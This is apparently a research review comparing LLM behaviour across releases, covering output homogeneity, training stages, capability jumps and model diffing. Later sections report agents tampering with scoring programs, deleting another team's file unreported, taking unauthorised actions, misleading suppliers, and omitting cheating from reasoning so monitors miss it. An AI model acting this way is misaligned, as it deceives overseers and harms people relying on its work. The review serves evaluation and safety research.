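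Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed five families of open models: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. They took one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, choosing models as close in size as they could find. Every model answered the same 279 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, 30 times each.

The researchers compared the answers on 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For each measure, they computed a within-model distance, between two answers that one model gave to the same question, and a between-model distance, between answers from two different models.

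From 2024 to 2026, the within-model distance changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, so newer models repeat themselves more. The between-model distance changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14, so the families grew further apart on most of these measures. The changes varied a lot between measures.

| What the measure compares | Change in between-model distance, 2024 to 2026 |
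|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Number of paragraphs for the length | −22.3% |
| Overall meaning | −10.0% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Length of the answer | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The models' answers have become more alike in layout but more distinctive in vocabulary and stock phrases. The significance test resampled the questions, so it does not show whether other families would follow the same pattern. The five families also make only ten pairs per year. Model size and architecture changed between releases as well, and the study of change over time left out the large proprietary models.

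"More consistent with themselves" means that a model gives similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. This is different from continuity between releases, because a model could give nearly the same answer thirty times and still answer quite differently from last year's model. Neither distance compares a release with its predecessor, although the data would allow it, since the three releases in each family answered the same questions under the same settings. The greater consistency of newer models would make that comparison easier, because a real change between releases stands out more when each model varies less.

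### Overall meaning and detailed content

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They collected answers from 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models suggested unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answered 100 open-ended questions from users. A separate small model turned each answer into an embedding, a vector that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. These embeddings describe the finished text, not the internal representations of the models that wrote it.

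Patel and colleagues divided the release dates into nine periods and measured the distance between answers from different developers' models within each period. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the general questions. They fitted the trend 1,000 times, each time choosing a different model to represent each family, and the trend was downward every time.

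The two studies agree where they measure the same thing. Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell, in their case by 10%. The studies disagree about what an embedding captures. Two answers to a question about sleeping better might have very similar embeddings even if one recommends less caffeine and the other an earlier bedtime. In one real pair, the embedding similarity was 0.85, but human raters scored the answers' overall similarity 2 out of 5.

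Qiu and colleagues compared embedding similarity with human judgments on 90 pairs of answers, each rated by three people. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the raters' judgments of shared meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Its correlation with judgments of similar form was 0.14, which was not significant. Embedding similarity is therefore a fair measure of whether models address the same themes, but a poor measure of whether they give the same advice. The re-tests of internal representations showed a similar difference between coarse and fine agreement.

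Greater self-consistency offers another explanation for the falling distance. If x and y are two embeddings scaled to length 1, then

1 − cos(x, y) = ½‖x − y‖²

Averaging over many answers from models A and B gives

distance between A and B = ½‖a − b‖² + ½(w_A + w_B)

where a and b are the average embeddings of the two models' answers, and w_A and w_B are their within-model distances. The between-model distance therefore includes each model's own variation. In a comparison of 18 recent models, Qiu and colleagues found a between-model distance of 0.176 and a within-model distance of 0.101, so more than half of the first figure came from models varying from one answer to the next.

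Starting from those figures, a 10% fall in the between-model distance would bring it to about 0.158. That could happen if the within-model distance fell to 0.083 while the models' average answers stayed equally far apart. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model for each question, so their data can't distinguish convergence between models from more repetition within each model. Increases in the between-model distance are easier to interpret. On word frequency, Qiu and colleagues found that the within-model distance fell from 0.097 to 0.080 while the between-model distance rose from 0.138 to 0.183. More repetition can't explain that rise, so the families did move apart.

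### One-word answers along a lineage

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for single words. It put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each in nearly all cases, and checked only whether the answers matched. The models agreed strongly. For example, oak made up 95% of the trees they named, while 31% of American students in an older survey named it first.

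Parikh scored each answer by how surprising it is, given what the other models answered:

score = −log₂ [(times other models gave this answer + 1) / (other models' answers + distinct answers)]

Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to the tree question, of which 790 were "oak" and the rest named nine other trees. Answering "oak" then scores 0.09 bits, and answering with a tree that no other model named scores about 9.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Each extra bit means its answers are half as likely among the other models. Scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

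The following table follows several lines of models through their releases in the panel. The scores are in bits.

| Models | Scores in release order | Largest change between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 5.5 | 1.32, 1.00, 1.14, 1.12, 1.21, 1.67, 1.35 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 | 1.35, 1.44, 1.19, 1.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.94, 1.37, 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 1.63, 1.98, 1.24, 1.13, 1.20 | 0.74 |
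| Grok 4.20 to 4.7 | 1.82, 1.44, 1.17, 1.19, 1.20 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324, v3.2, v4-pro | 1.61, 3.23, 1.81 | 1.62 |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about ±0.2 bits, so the smallest steps may be noise. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional over successive releases. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when several models became less conventional again. Across the six largest lineages together, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27. When Parikh compared small and large models separately, it weakened to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant, so there is no general trend towards conventionality.

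DeepSeek's v3.2 changed twice as much as any other model in the table. The other models were about a third as likely to give its answers as those of v3-0324, and it was the third most unusual of the 105 models. The v4 models then returned to 1.81 and 1.89. As with the mid-sized Pythia model, comparing only v3-0324 with v4 would have missed the unusual release between them.

A small change in score doesn't show that two releases are alike. The scores of v3-0324 and v4-pro differ by only 0.2, but the two models could still favour different answers on many of the prompts. Parikh compared v3-0324 and v3.2 directly and found that their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

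Much of that jump came from v3.2 varying its answers more. It gave the same answer all eight times in only 7 categories, compared with 35 for v3-0324. When Parikh set the models to always choose their most likely next token, v3.2 scored 2.03 and v3-0324 scored 1.48, which narrowed the gap from 1.62 bits to 0.55.

A provider's settings can also produce differences that look like changes between generations. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. They averaged 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off. That difference is larger than most of the steps in the table, so a new release could seem more conventional only because its provider turned reasoning on by default.

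Related models share particular rare answers more often than would be expected from how often, and how far, each model strays from the common answers. Of the 93 models that had a relative in the panel, 56 had a relative as their most similar model, compared with about 43 expected from those tendencies alone. No single pair of models stood out once Parikh allowed for the same tendencies. Parikh's families include models of different sizes from the same generation, so the results don't show how much passes from one release to its successor.

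### What later training contributes

DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 on the same base model, the text predictor produced by the first and largest stage of training. According to the DeepSeek release notes Parikh cites, v3.2 came from continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. One of the largest behavioural changes in the study therefore came from later training alone, which a developer can redo much more often than it can train a new base model.

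Parikh scored saved versions of open models after each stage of later training to see where conformity arises. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, made the biggest difference, lowering OLMo 3.1 32B's score from 5.88 bits to 2.44. Training on people's preferences then lowered it to 2.18, and reinforcement learning to 2.15. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, since a base model only continues text.

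Parikh separated the two effects by looking at the probabilities each base model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the crowd's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share, but it seems to have made the models give the answer the base model already favoured more consistently.

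Supervised fine-tuning may also give models new preferences. When Parikh asked models to pick any word, 46% of all answers were "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave that word in 199 tries, but after supervised fine-tuning "serendipity" was its top answer, at 14%. The training examples included a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is a correlation, but it suggests how models could come to share a quirk through AI-written training data without sharing a view of the world.

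Qiu and colleagues also found that many differences between models, including their characteristic openings and closings, appear during supervised fine-tuning. When they compared two training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the distance between the models in overall meaning fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training, and then to 0.164. Parikh, however, saw little movement after supervised fine-tuning. Both findings could be right, because Parikh measured each pipeline's distance from 105 other models on one-word answers, while Qiu and colleagues compared two pipelines with each other on long answers.

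If later training causes much of the change in behaviour between releases, tools for reading a model's internal representations might still work on a release that behaves very differently. A probe trained on v3-0324 might work on v3.2, for example, because the two models share a base. Researchers could check this, since DeepSeek publishes the models' parameters. Conversely, a new base model given similar later training could behave much like its predecessor even though its representations have changed. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the models' answers alone.

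### Cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

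| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Models of the same period differ by a factor of more than 60 in how often they cheat. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol have nearly the same score in Parikh's study, so two models can be equally conventional in their choice of words even though one developer's models cheat far more than another's. Whatever leads models to choose the same words, such as "oak", does not seem to lead them to behave alike.

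The best comparison of a model with its successor is between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, where the rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1%. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, 7.8%, is well below 14.1%, though the Opus 5 figure also has a margin of error. Google's drop, from 62.8% to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models, is much larger, but it compares a model from the small, fast Flash line with models outside it. The rates for two Gemini 4 models also differ by a factor of more than two, so a finding about one model may not hold for others in its generation.

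Barak expected the propensity for misconduct to change continuously from model to model. The fall from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 doesn't contradict that in the mathematical sense of "continuous", but using Opus 5's rate to predict Opus 5.5's would have given a figure more than three times the actual rate. The next change could be an equally large increase. Part of the fall might also come from a better ability to recognise tests.

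The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability and seemed to depend heavily on how each developer trained its models. An AI monitor counted the attempts, so the true rates may be higher. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) argues that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The sophistication could grow even if the rate doesn't, and AISI similarly warns that the same rate of cheating could do more damage in a stronger model.

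If the details of training largely determine the rate, knowing that the next model will be more capable does little to help predict its conduct. The developer would need to know what will change in the training recipe and what effect each change will have. That is harder than extending a trend line, though the developer does control the recipe.

Some safety results got worse from one release to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions in simulated tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's cheating test, but the two tests measure different things, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the earlier problem.

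Opus 5.5 is a similar case. It had a low rate of cheating on Gray Swan's tasks, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. In that test, each model ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. A developer that tracked honesty across generations with only one measure could easily miss a problem that another would reveal.

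AISI also found that the usual ways of catching cheating work better on some models than on others. When asked about their cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question because it adjusts how much it writes from one action to the next. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore become much less useful when a developer changes how the model decides how much to write. In December 2026, AISI reported that recent models write out less of their reasoning than earlier ones did.

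### Steps in ability

Abilities can change much faster than the propensities these tests measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which models must figure out unfamiliar interactive environments. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, although people could solve every environment. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

OpenAI's models improved sharply between releases at breaking into AISI's hardest simulated company network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

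These numbers somewhat exaggerate how sudden the change was. Breaking into a whole network takes many steps, and a model that can do most of them still fails. If an attack has 20 independent steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%. A developer that measured the individual steps would have seen the change coming earlier. But network defenders care whether the whole attack works, and it went from failure to near-certain success in a single main release.

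This is the steep curve that worried Kulveit's reader, and it falls between two releases. GPT-5.6 Sol could never succeed at such an attack, so safety lessons from it would not have covered how a model behaves when it can. The test doesn't address whether the other lessons from that model carried over.

Ability does not always rise with each release either. In the vending machine test, Opus 5.5 ended with an average of $9,235 over six runs, less than the $11,182 that Opus 5 made. A developer that assumes a new model is at least as good as the old one at everything may therefore be wrong, including about skills that a safety plan relies on, such as reviewing another model's work.

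### Comparing two versions directly

Most of these studies score two releases separately and compare the results, which can only reveal differences that the test's designers thought to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for unexpected differences. They gave the same 1,000 prompts from real users to the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025.

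The researchers compared the answers in two ways. In the first, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and they grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a general claim, such as "the preview uses more tables". In the second, they ran both sets of answers through another language model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one set. This method needs only the text of the answers, not access to the internals of the models being compared. An AI judge then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

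Both methods found undocumented changes. The stable version wrote more conversationally, while the preview used more structure. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and mathematical equations in 5.2% and 11.1%. These changes occurred between two versions with the same name, a much smaller step than a new generation. They are harmless in themselves, but a twentyfold increase in tables could cause trouble for a business whose software reads the model's answers.

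Kempf and colleagues also tested the approach on a version of Qwen2.5 7B that researchers had deliberately trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, even though it appeared in only 3.4% of the pairs of answers. Only the first method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

The results depend on the prompts, however. In another test, researchers trained a Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this, because few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and it almost never did. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. A developer has that access to both its old and new models, and could also choose prompts that test the behaviours it worries about, such as how a model reports on work that has gone badly.
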